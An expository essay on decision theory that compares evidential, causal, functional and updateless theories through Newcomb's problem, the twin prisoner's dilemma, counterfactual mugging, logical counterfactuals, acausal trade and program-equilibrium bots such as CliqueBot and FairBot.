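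Ahmed has another argument, which assumes less self-knowledge. Suppose you know that smoking would be bad news, and you also know that if you abstain, this will be your reason. Then abstaining shows that you follow EDT but is no evidence about your genes. But in Schwarz's story you don't know whether smoking would be bad news for you, because you don't know whether you already have the gene. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that his story is coherent. If it is, the tickle defence protects EDT only for agents who know themselves well. Lewis similarly granted that the defence works for a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge, but thought that a decision theory should also give good advice to everyone else.

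### Does self-knowledge remove the correlation with a twin?

If smoking gives you no further evidence about whether you have the lesion once you know your desires, then your choice might also give you no further evidence about your twin's choice once you know your own mind. Evidentialists who use the tickle defence would then have no reason to cooperate.

Jeffrey and Eells both accepted this result. In Eells's treatment of Newcomb's problem, an agent has learned enough about her own beliefs and desires by the end of deliberation (he called this a "metatickle") that her act gives her no further evidence. Jeffrey applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma, writing that by the end of deliberation "I know nearly as much about his choice" as the act itself will reveal. Jeffrey also proposed that an agent should evaluate her acts as if she had already decided on one of them. Suppose you have decided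 to cooperate and expect that your twin has too. If you now defected, you would get 2 instead of 1. If you have decided to defect, you expect your twin to defect, and switching to cooperation would lower your payoff by 1. So defecting is the only decision you would be content to carry out.

It is less clear that deliberation would lead an agent there. Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a gradual process in which an agent becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently looks better. Following Eells, he assumed that her act becomes less informative as she gets surer of it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who starts out undecided first leans toward taking one box. As her confidence grows, the correlation weakens until the two options have equal value. She stops there, nearly sure that she will take one box but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". With the payoffs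 of the twin prisoner's dilemma, the same process would stop when the gap between a and b had shrunk to one half.

Huttegger objects that she has no reason to stop deliberating just because the options are equally good. Her act is still correlated with the state of the world, so she may have more to learn. In his model the gap keeps shrinking even while she is undecided, and she ends up certain that she will take both boxes. This reconciles EDT with CDT, provided deliberation reveals everything the act could indicate. Huttegger accepts that it may not for someone who believes the predictor understands her decisions better than she does. He thinks such a person isn't fully effective as an agent, because she expects something other than her beliefs, desires and decision rule to influence what she does.

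The opposite answer is that an agent's choice remains informative until she has made it. Schwarz argues that smoking provides new evidence while you are still undecided. It stops doing so once you are certain you will smoke, but by then you have made up your mind. The point is stronger in the case of a twin, because an agent can know all her beliefs and desires, and know that her twin shares them, without yet having worked out what they lead her to do. Likewise, one of Hofstadter's schoolchildren can know that the other is dividing the same numbers before either of them has the answer.

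An example shows when each answer is right. Suppose you and another player share a temperament, which is equally likely to be generous or selfish. Generous people cooperate 90% of the time and selfish people 10% of the time. If you don't know your temperament, the probability that the other player matches you is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is enough for an EDT agent to cooperate. Now suppose you learn by introspection that you are generous. The other player will cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever you do, so your choice is no evidence of theirs and you should defect.

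But if the other player is an exact copy in the same situation, finding out that you are generous doesn't change the correlation between your choices. You may still choose either option, or change your mind at the last minute, and your copy will do the same. The probability that your copy chooses an option stays at 1 if you choose it and 0 if you don't. For these probabilities to converge, as Huttegger's model requires, you would have to stop believing that the other player is a copy.

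The tickle defence therefore leaves the correlation between exact copies intact, but it can remove much or all of the correlation between agents who are only similar, because what they share is often something each can discover about herself, such as her values or the theory she follows. This makes it hard to extend the evidential argument beyond copies, since two people may choose alike nine times out of ten and still have no evidential reason to cooperate.

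### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives the evidential view a mathematical form, starting from a problem about learning rather than from puzzles. The researchers, most of them at Google, wanted a theory of how artificial agents can learn among other agents who are also learning. In the usual theory, an agent forms beliefs about an environment that doesn't include the agent itself. An embedded agent instead considers hypotheses about whole "universes", each of which describes how the agent and everything else, including other agents, behave.

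The agent begins with a probability w(λ) for each universe λ. It then evaluates an action x as follows.

1. It supposes that it takes x.
2. It updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, so that universes in which it was likely to take x become more probable: w(λ | x) = w(λ) × λ(x) / ρ(x). Here λ(x) is the probability of x in universe λ, and ρ(x) is the average of these over all universes.
3. It uses the updated probabilities to predict what it will observe and how much reward it will get.

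The agent does this for each action, takes the one with the highest expected reward, and then updates on both the action and what it observes. An ordinary learning agent would update only on the observation. The rule is a form of EDT that extends Everitt and colleagues' version for agents who make many decisions in sequence.

The second step matters only if the agent's beliefs about itself are linked to its beliefs about others. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if these beliefs are independent, an embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary one. They expect such links to be common, because agents may have found similar solutions to similar problems or may share an origin, as with AI systems built from one base model or organisms that share genes. An agent that takes these links into account can use its own deliberation as evidence about how similar agents will act.

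In their main example, two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each cares only about the current round, so neither has any reason to build a reputation. The payoffs are those used above, each increased by 1, which leaves the threshold unchanged. Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other being an identical copy. If the other is not a copy, the agent assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from a large set of policies.

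If the other agent is a copy, it will match any choice, and if it isn't, the choice is no evidence about what it will do. The gap between a and b is therefore the probability that the other agent is a copy, and an embedded agent cooperates when this is above one half. Suppose α is 0.1, and that a policy drawn from the stock would defect in each of the first few rounds with probability one half. Both agents start by defecting. Since copies always match, each matching round is evidence that the agents are copies. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a copy is 47% after three rounds and 64% after four, so both cooperate from the fifth round on.

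This doesn't always happen. If the agents think that many policies defect forever, a long run of joint defection is weaker evidence that the other is a copy. When such policies make up a fifth of the stock, for example, agents with α at or below one sixth never start cooperating. The same two agents, with the same payoffs and reasoning, can cooperate or defect forever depending on the prior probability they began with.

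### The equilibrium and its limits

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in game theory, no player can gain by changing policy while the others keep theirs fixed. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues define a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its actions indicate, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Two agents who each believe "I cooperate if and only if the other does" are in such an equilibrium when both cooperate. In repeated games, embedded agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if they start out giving some probability to the true universe and never rule out any action in advance.

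This result is weaker than it may seem. If both agents always cooperate, neither sees what happens when it defects, so neither tests its belief that the other would defect too. Mutual defection can also be a subjective embedded equilibrium. In a more general setting, where agents have to learn their rewards from experience, any set of deterministic policies can provably be such an equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. The result therefore shows that cooperation is consistent with evidential reasoning, but not that we should expect it.

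The framework does not show that EDT is correct either. Meulemans and colleagues adopted the evidential rule partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because today's AI prediction models estimate conditional probabilities. They also argue that CDT suits an agent that acts on a system from outside, but that an embedded agent's deliberation is itself a process within the universe, so treating it as an outside intervention throws away useful evidence. A causal theorist can agree that deliberation is part of the universe and still deny that the evidence it provides is a reason to act.

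The paper also claims an advantage over functional decision theory, which relies on logical counterfactuals. These are statements about what would follow if a fixed computation gave an output that it does not give, and nobody has a satisfactory mathematical account of them. An embedded agent doesn't need them because it is uncertain which program it is running, so it considers both cooperating and defecting possible. It only needs ordinary conditional probability to work out which universe it is probably in, given each action.

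This works as long as the agent gives every action some probability. But an agent that learns about itself may become certain that it will cooperate, and then probabilities conditional on its defecting are undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define them either by taking the limit of a series of beliefs approaching certainty or by supplying a separate distribution that specifies how the agents' policies depend on one another. Different choices here give different answers about what defecting would have indicated. The framework avoids logical counterfactuals while the agent is uncertain, but in the limit it needs an extra assumption that serves a similar purpose.

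### Where the probability of a match comes from

EDT bases its advice on conditional probabilities but doesn't provide them. Vassend argues that evidentialists can't leave these probabilities to the agent, though some may be content to. On Vassend's argument, if agents may justify their probabilities in any way they like, an evidentialist can adopt the same ones as a causal theorist, and the two theories no longer differ.

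A track record can sometimes provide the justification. Schwarz describes an experiment in which you take a pill that stops you from forming memories for a few minutes. You then choose either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $10, and the money goes to your favourite charity. The experimenter says that you faced the same choice yesterday, also after taking the pill, and that the opaque box contains $1,000 only if you took it alone, so your near twin is yourself a day earlier. You have watched the experimenter correctly predict many other people's choices, which gives you good reason to think that people in this situation repeat themselves. An EDT agent takes only the opaque box if doing so raises the probability of the $1,000 by more than one percentage point.

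Without a record, an agent might appeal to simplicity. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. Someone who thinks simpler universes are more probable should therefore start with a high α. This is a reason to take the possibility of copies seriously, but it covers only exact copies and unrelated agents, not the many agents who are only somewhat alike. An agent also can't use it to work out how likely a particular stranger is to match her choice.

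An agent playing against someone she will never observe has no record or earlier rounds to learn from. With the payoffs used here, she has evidential grounds to cooperate only if her choice shifts the probability that the other cooperates by more than one half, given everything she already knows about herself. Knowing that the other agent exists and thinks in much the same way doesn't establish that. She needs a justified estimate of how often such agents make the same choice, and she has to get it without observing them.

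## The view that one chooses the output of a computation

An agent who will never observe her twin usually has to estimate how often the two choose alike. She doesn't need to estimate this if the twin runs exactly the same computation, because a computation has only one output for a given input. Building on this point, some decision theorists think an agent should see herself as choosing the output of a computation, and should consider what follows wherever anyone runs or predicts that computation. Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory are versions of this view.

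### From timeless to functional decision theory

Nozick had challenged one-boxers to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from cases in which a gene causes both a choice and an early death. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) answers with an invented gene that makes its carriers prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclined to chew gum. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew gum die of the abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum is evidence of carrying the gene, but it is still a good idea because it protects both groups against the abscesses.

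Causal theorists accept that a causal agent has reason to commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes its forecast. But she has no reason to commit to avoiding gum, since no commitment can change her genes. Yudkowsky concludes that the two problems differ even from a causal agent's point of view.

Timeless decision theory (TDT) represents the difference in a causal diagram, which uses arrows to show what affects what. It adds a node for the output of an abstract computation and treats the agent's decision as that output. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's act and the prediction both depend on this node, so a different decision would change both. In the gum case, the act depends on the node but the gene does not. A TDT agent therefore takes one box and chews gum. It also cooperates with a copy of itself. Yudkowsky presents the theory as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality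 and argues that causal and evidential agents who could rewrite themselves would often choose to imitate a TDT agent.

A year earlier, Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, approached the problem from the position of a program with access to its own source code S and an input X, which contains all its memories and observations. In Dai's account, the choice between returning Y and Z on this input changes how any larger program that calls S with input X will run. It also changes how a program will run if it calls another subroutine that must logically give the same output as S. Dai treats the physical universe as one such larger program, and the agent picks the output that makes the universe run as the agent prefers.

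Dai's agent also never updates its probabilities on what it observes. It uses an observation only to identify the input for which it is choosing an output. In ordinary cases it acts as if it had updated. In one of Dai's examples, the agent predicts the colours of balls drawn without replacement from an urn of five red and five white balls. The best rule for turning past draws into predictions is the one a Bayesian would use, so after one red draw the agent gives red a probability of 4/9. Dai's proposal became updateless decision theory (UDT).

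*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) restated the approach as a rival to CDT and EDT and called it functional decision theory (FDT). *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) later defended FDT in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

### When two things depend on one computation

If a calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, you can be fairly sure that any other working calculator will show the same. This would hold even for two calculators on opposite sides of the universe whose makers had discovered arithmetic independently. When two physical systems compute the same function, both depend on that function, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call "subjunctive dependence". If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, however, that is only a coincidence, and buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

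CDT, EDT and FDT differ in what an agent changes when she imagines choosing differently. An EDT agent updates all her beliefs on the act, and a CDT agent changes only the act and its effects. An FDT agent changes the output of her decision procedure and whatever depends on that output, including other people's predictions of it. She picks the act A with the highest value of

F(A) = Σ P(S, if my procedure outputs A) × u(A, S)

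In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, F is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, the same as for an EDT agent. The FDT agent doesn't believe that her choice sends a signal into the past. By the time she chooses, she may be almost certain that the box is full, because she knows that her procedure recommends one-boxing. She still leaves the $1,000, because when she imagines her procedure recommending both boxes, she also imagines that the predictor foresaw it.

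Yudkowsky and Soares answer the dominance argument in the same way. They compare imagining a different choice with the same prediction to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 when the sum is still 7336. A causal theorist will reply that the box, unlike the calculator's display, is already full or empty.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an FDT agent cooperates with an exact copy of herself because both players run the same procedure. If she is unsure whether the other player is a copy or unrelated to her, she cooperates when the probability of a copy is above one half. The embedded agents described earlier do the same.

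FDT differs from EDT in the smoking lesion. Whether the agent gets cancer doesn't depend on what her reasoning concludes, so if she puts her chance of cancer at q, it stays at q whichever option she imagines. With the utilities used earlier, smoking is worth 1 − 100q and not smoking is worth −100q, so she smokes, without needing the tickle defence. But Yudkowsky and Soares think philosophers should abandon this case. They point out that nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke, so smoking would not be correlated with the lesion.

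They prefer a case in which self-knowledge doesn't help an EDT agent. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either she has no termites and will pay when she reads the letter, or she has termites and won't pay. The letter explains all this.

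Once the letter has arrived, paying would prove that she has no termites and refusing would prove that she has them, so an EDT agent pays, even though paying has no effect on whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is t, someone who would refuse loses $1,000,000 × t on average, while someone who would pay loses that plus $1,000 × (1 − t). An FDT agent refuses, because the output of her procedure affects when she gets such letters but not whether she has termites. A CDT agent also refuses.

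The same distinction applies to people who are merely similar. In the earlier example, two players with a shared temperament make the same choice with probability 0.82, which is enough for an EDT agent to cooperate. But if temperament only influences each player's choice, as the lesion does, and neither choice depends on what the other player's reasoning would conclude, an FDT agent defects.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give a case against CDT that avoids the objection that the predictor rewards irrationality. Death, a perfect predictor, will be waiting for you tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, whichever you choose. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 to you. For $1 you can buy a truly random coin, which even Death can't predict, and so get a 50% chance of escape. They argue that a CDT agent would decline. She treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so she calculates that one of the two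 cities already gives her at least a 50% chance of surviving. An FDT agent buys the coin, as an EDT agent would. Most causal theorists, however, deny that CDT gets cases of this kind wrong.

### The counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case that separates choosing an act from choosing a policy. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You knew nothing about this until after the toss, and you will never meet Omega again.

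| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of $4,950. After the coin lands tails, paying costs $100, and the person who pays knows they will never receive the $10,000. This makes the case harder than Newcomb's problem, where a one-boxer expects to leave with the million.

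The best policy can include an act that is a pure loss, because a policy also covers situations that never arise. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay Omega when asked, although both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. TDT evaluates acts from the agent's current state of knowledge, and LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes TDT's answer as seemingly undefined. UDT and FDT agents pay, because they judge the policy by the probabilities they had before they learned how the coin fell.

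Dai's first version of UDT chose an output for one input at a time rather than a whole policy. Suppose two copies of an agent see different numbers, 1 and 2, and both win a prize if one goes left and the other goes right. A copy that considers only its own number has no reason to prefer either direction. McAllister (2011) sets out the revised rule in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Without using any observation, the agent calculates the expected utility of every complete mapping from inputs to outputs and selects the best one, f*. When it receives input X, it returns f*(X). Both copies can now follow "left on 1, right on 2".

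The best policy depends on which situations seemed possible beforehand. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you meet this predictor with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying Omega is the better policy only if 4,950 × (1 − p) is greater than 10,000 × p, which means p must be below about 0.33. UDT therefore needs a starting set of probabilities. If those probabilities are strange, the agent will follow strange policies, and no observation will correct it.

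Another commenter compared the case to a friend who buys you a $100 lottery ticket while you are out, when only two tickets remain and one wins $10,000. The ticket loses, and the friend asks for the $100. Many people would pay, though partly for the sake of the friendship. *Commitment* may describe this better than *choice*. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a July 2026 post, proposes treating such recommendations as a way of cooperating with one's past self, and so as separate from decision theory.

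### Supposing that a computation gives a different answer

If an agent's procedure outputs "cooperate", it does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. To follow FDT, the agent has to consider what would happen if the procedure output "defect", even though that output is logically impossible. The theory therefore depends on logical counterfactuals, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no satisfactory account of them. They assume that the agent already has a correct diagram of what depends on her procedure, and they say that how to construct one is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

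Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a philosophy journal and published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He points out that in ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. So if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. The agent's probabilities would also become incoherent, because she would have to stay certain of basic arithmetic while denying something it entails.

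The five-and-ten problem shows how this can spoil even a trivial decision. A program that knows its own source code must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It looks for a proof of what it will get if it takes each bill, then takes the one with the higher proven payoff. Suppose it first looks for a proof of the statement "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing."

1. If the program finds such a proof, it takes the $5.
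2. It then gets $5, so the first half of the statement is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and the program can prove this about itself.
5. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement.

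The proof therefore exists, and given enough time to search, the program finds it and takes the $5. Every step is valid. The statement is true as an ordinary logical conditional, but the program uses it as a claim about what it would have got by choosing differently, and that claim is false. Ordinary logical conditionals therefore can't replace logical counterfactuals.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its being false may be impossible. But those mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, and the program gets into trouble because it can work out its own choice. Schwarz asks why the agent can't suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses differently, which involves no contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which she imagines having another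 decision procedure. They object that the predictor examined her actual procedure, so she would still have to imagine that procedure giving a different output.

Abram Demski, who has worked on UDT, replied in the comments on MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He calls the difficulty serious but thinks CDT and EDT will also face it once the agent is a program that can prove facts about its own acts. That seems right for EDT, which has trouble with acts of probability zero. The embedded agents described earlier avoid the problem only while they are uncertain what they will do. FDT is still worse off, because it relies on logical counterfactuals in every decision, not just when an agent can predict itself with certainty.

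### What counts as the same computation

MacAskill imagines a calculator from a foreign country that shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. It computes the same thing as ours if people there use the sign the opposite way, but something different if they use it as we do. He thinks there is no fact about which computation it is running beyond the physical process and how we interpret it. Whether a predictor has run your decision procedure would then also depend on how someone interprets the predictor's workings. Under a loose enough interpretation, part of the US economy might happen to match your procedure, and you would have to imagine the economy changing along with your choice.

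One commenter replies that FDT needs only for the two calculators to be isomorphic, meaning that each state of one corresponds to a state of the other. If your simulation chooses in French, its "une boîte" still corresponds to your "one box". This answers the point about notation, because the predictor's response shows which output counts as one-boxing. It doesn't settle how closely two different procedures must correspond before one depends on the other. Demski thinks that anyone who explains minds in terms of computation needs facts of this kind anyway, but he accepts that a good theory must not tie your choice to the economy, and that nobody has produced such a theory.

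The problem is pressing because few predictors would run your procedure. In MacAskill's example, a predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. This method doesn't resemble your reasoning, so FDT seems to recommend two-boxing. MacAskill objects that the appeal of one-boxing never depended on how the predictor worked. Demski and others accept two-boxing here, which is close to Neal's position on predictors that use statistics. Their answer is consistent, but it means FDT gives much less support to cooperation between agents who are only statistically alike than the twin examples suggest.

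MacAskill also argues that a tiny physical change can sharply change FDT's advice. Suppose a lesion-like process affects both your choice and the contents of one of two boxes. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose a simple agent replaces part of the process, looking at the lesion and filling the box accordingly, and that this agent gradually becomes more sophisticated. At some point it counts as predicting you, and FDT switches to recommending that you take only that box.

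Defenders answer that all decision theories have thresholds. If the price of one hotel rises gradually, you eventually switch to another. But when you switch hotels, the two are almost equally good, whereas in MacAskill's series the advantage of one-boxing could jump by nearly a million dollars. Treating dependence as a matter of degree would remove the jump. If one-boxing instead of two-boxing would raise the chance of a full box by d, its expected advantage is $1,000,000 × d − $1,000. This changes smoothly with d, and the advice switches at d = 0.001, where the two options are equally good. FDT already allows for imperfect predictors, so this is a natural extension, but it requires a way to measure how much one process depends on the output of another.

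### Accepting a certain loss

In MacAskill's best-known case, you must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. A long-dead predictor simulated you and left a note explaining that she put the bomb in Left only because she predicted that you would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and you are the last person in the universe, so nobody will respond to your choice.

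FDT recommends Left. If your procedure output "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and put no bomb there, and you would save $100. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: when you know exactly what each option will bring, you should take the one that brings the most.

Demski replies that you should judge the choice by the probabilities that define the problem. A policy of taking Left carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death and otherwise saves $100. It is the better policy unless you value avoiding such a death at more than $10²⁶. Demski thinks complaining about the bomb is like complaining about a good bet after losing it.

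Other defenders cite a case based on an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who can tell when people are lying will rescue you only if you will pay her $1,000 in town. Paying once you are in town would violate Guaranteed Payoffs, so a driver who knows you follow it will leave you to die. The case shows that accepting the principle can harm you, but not that paying is rational once you are safe. MacAskill can say, as causal theorists do about one-boxing, that it is rational to become a person who pays.

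Dai made a more limited concession in the same discussion. The case doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb and you see one, you can conclude that you are the real person and that the predictor has made her rare mistake, so even a UDT agent takes Right. If it did see a bomb, you might be the simulation yourself, and taking Left could save the real person $100. But, as in Neal's simulation argument, someone who cares only about herself, whether she is real or simulated, would choose as if she were real and take Right. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". Dai thinks this may not matter when designing an AI, but people seem to have such values.

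Schwarz makes the same objection with lower stakes. You can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and the blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this "insane", since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. But an FDT agent refuses only if the blackmailer rarely targets refusers by mistake. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the demand is for $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. If the blackmailer wrongly targets 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average, and the agent refuses. At 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and the agent pays.

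Schwarz also describes a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, and he is miserable, while a CDT agent in his position would be childless and content. A defender of FDT can reply that a family of consistent CDT agents would have died out. As with Newcomb's millionaires, which theory does better depends on whether one also counts how people come to face the choice.

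### Whether FDT agents do better

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by its results. They claim that it does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, meaning one where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it. They concede that they can't define fairness precisely. For example, a game that punishes anyone who acts like a particular FDT agent seems unfair to that agent, although it responds only to behaviour. Schwarz adds that a causal theorist won't accept Newcomb's problem as fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

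MacAskill thinks the claim confuses two questions: which act is right and which decision procedure is best to have. CDT can answer both. Under CDT, you should defect in a prisoner's dilemma, but if others will respond to what kind of person you are, you should become the kind who cooperates. To build a successful agent, Schwarz would keep CDT and give the agent altruistic values, which are enough to make twins who follow CDT cooperate.

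Demski offers a more exact standard, that a UDT agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility according to its starting probabilities. MacAskill had objected that, under this standard, someone who at first expected to prefer avocado sandwiches would have to keep ordering them after discovering that he prefers hummus. This is a misunderstanding, because "order whichever I turn out to like" is a better policy even by the starting probabilities. The standard is clear for a single agent in a well-defined game. But a causal theorist has no reason to accept it as the test of a rational act, and it doesn't determine what happens when several agents each choose policies based on the others' policies.

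Dai came to doubt that the approach had solved the problem. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he writes that he is "really not sure" whether UDT is even on the right track. His list of unsolved problems includes logical counterfactuals and selfish values. It also includes a case in which many UDT agents and a few CDT agents are paired at random for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, without knowing who is who. If 90% are UDT agents and cooperate, then with the payoffs used here each of them averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, while the CDT agents, who defect, average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The CDT agents gain more, even though cooperation is still the best policy for the UDT agents to share.

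Dai also points out that UDT assumes an agent with access to its own source code, for which the relationship between its choice and another agent's is a well-defined mathematical problem. Humans lack this access, so a person who wonders whether a stranger is running the same computation can't inspect her own computation or the stranger's. Dai knows of no settled account of how she should reason about the question.

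## Trade between agents who can only predict each other

In an acausal trade, each party does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same in return. The parties may have little in common, and each knows about the other only what it can work out by reasoning.

### The steps of a trade

Suppose two civilizations are so far apart that no signal can ever pass between them. The first wants as many forests as possible, anywhere in the universe, but has poor soil and plenty of metal. The second wants as many observatories as possible, but has good soil and little metal. Each can therefore make what the other wants, which sets back its own goals by 1 unit and advances the other's by 5. A trade would go as follows from the first civilization's side.

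1. It infers that a civilization like the second probably exists, from what it knows about physics, the evolution of life and the goals that minds tend to have.
2. It models what the second civilization wants and what policy it follows. In particular, it asks whether the second would plant forests for strangers who build observatories, and only for them.
3. It works out terms that both would accept, which here means that each side pays 1.
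4. It builds the observatories.
5. It expects that the second civilization has reasoned in the same way and plants the forests, though it will never find out.

If both carry out their part, each gains 4. To benefit from such a trade, an agent must care about things it cannot observe. A civilization that cared only about forests it could visit would gain nothing from trees on the far side of the universe.

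Let e be the probability that the partner exists, and r the probability that it reciprocates if it exists. Giving up 1 brings an expected return of 5 × e × r, so the trade is worth making only if e × r is above 0.2. If both probabilities are 0.5, their product is 0.25 and the expected net gain is 0.25. If both are 0.4, the product is 0.16 and the expected net loss is 0.2.

This calculation assumes that the partner gives nothing to an agent who doesn't pay. As with the twin, the decision depends on the gap between a, the probability of receiving the forests if you pay, and b, the probability if you don't. Paying is worthwhile only if a − b is above 0.2, so a partner who plants forests for everyone gives you no reason to pay.

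The size of this gap depends on the decision theory. For a CDT agent it is zero, because the agent's actions can't affect a place it cannot reach, so it never cooperates. An EDT agent cooperates if its own cooperation is strong enough evidence of its partner's. An FDT agent considers whether its partner's prediction depends on the output of the FDT agent's own decision procedure.

A natural objection is that each side could cheat by accepting the benefit and keeping its resources. One-boxers can reply, as they do in Newcomb's problem, that a partner who predicts well would have foreseen the cheating and given nothing. But Newcomb's predictor has usually examined the person it predicts, whereas distant trading partners have never examined each other.

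### Doubt on both sides

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, wrote the 2017 series of posts *Acausal trade* because he had never really understood the idea. The series begins with a simple model of N rooms, each of which may or may not contain an agent. An agent can act only in its own room, but it can sacrifice some of its own utility to raise the utility of agents in other rooms. The agents never meet, and they may not know how many rooms there are or what the others want. Armstrong keeps the number of rooms finite and stipulates that a fair deal benefits both parties equally.

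He then assumes that an agent loses more of its own utility with each further unit it gives the other. The loss per unit starts near zero and reaches x once the agent has given x, so the total loss is x²/2. Suppose two such agents each think the other exists with probability q. If both follow the same policy of giving x, each expects to receive q × x, for a net gain of q × x − x²/2. This is largest when x = q.

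| Probability that the other exists | Each gives | Cost | Expected receipt | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Halving the probability cuts the gain to a quarter, and cutting it to a tenth leaves a hundredth of the gain. Armstrong calls this the "double decrease". Doubt lowers the chance that anyone is there to give you something, and it also lowers how much they would give, because they have the same doubt about you. Trade here shrinks gradually as the probability falls, instead of stopping abruptly at 0.2 as it does with the fixed exchange of 1 for 5.

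A large number of agents could compensate for this. If there are n other agents, all certain to exist, each agent in Armstrong's model gains n/2, or more if one act can benefit several of them at once. At the end of the series, Armstrong thinks that most of the obstacles are practical, and that there may be so many possible agents that a lot of trade happens despite them.

Being unusual is one such obstacle. Distant agents can estimate which kinds of minds are common, but they can't learn that you in particular exist. If your goals are rare, few agents will do anything for them. If your way of making decisions is also rare, you can refuse to help them in return without changing what anyone expects of your civilization. Armstrong accepts that if every agent is unusual enough, no trade will take place.

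Armstrong sets aside a more ambitious kind of deal, in which agents honour the bargain they would have made before they knew their goals. This would extend updateless reasoning to an agent's own values, and all the agents would maximize one combined utility function. He questions why an agent that already has its goals would accept a deal that gives it nothing at the moment it accepts.

### I predict you predicting me

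The second step of the trade contains a regress. To predict whether the other civilization will plant forests, the first must predict what the other expects of it, which depends on what the other thinks the first expects, and so on. If each side tries to predict the other by fully simulating it, each simulation contains another simulation and neither finishes.

The clearest work on stopping this regress concerns computer programs that can read each other's source code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program reads the other and then chooses a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player gains by submitting a different program.

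In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot. It avoids the regress because it only compares two texts and doesn't have to predict the other program's behavior. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 1 each. A player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 0, so the pair is an equilibrium. The equilibrium is fragile, because if somebody adds a comment to one copy or rewrites it in another programming language, the two programs defect against each other.

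### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could recognize a cooperative partner written by someone else. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because it cooperates only when its opponent does.

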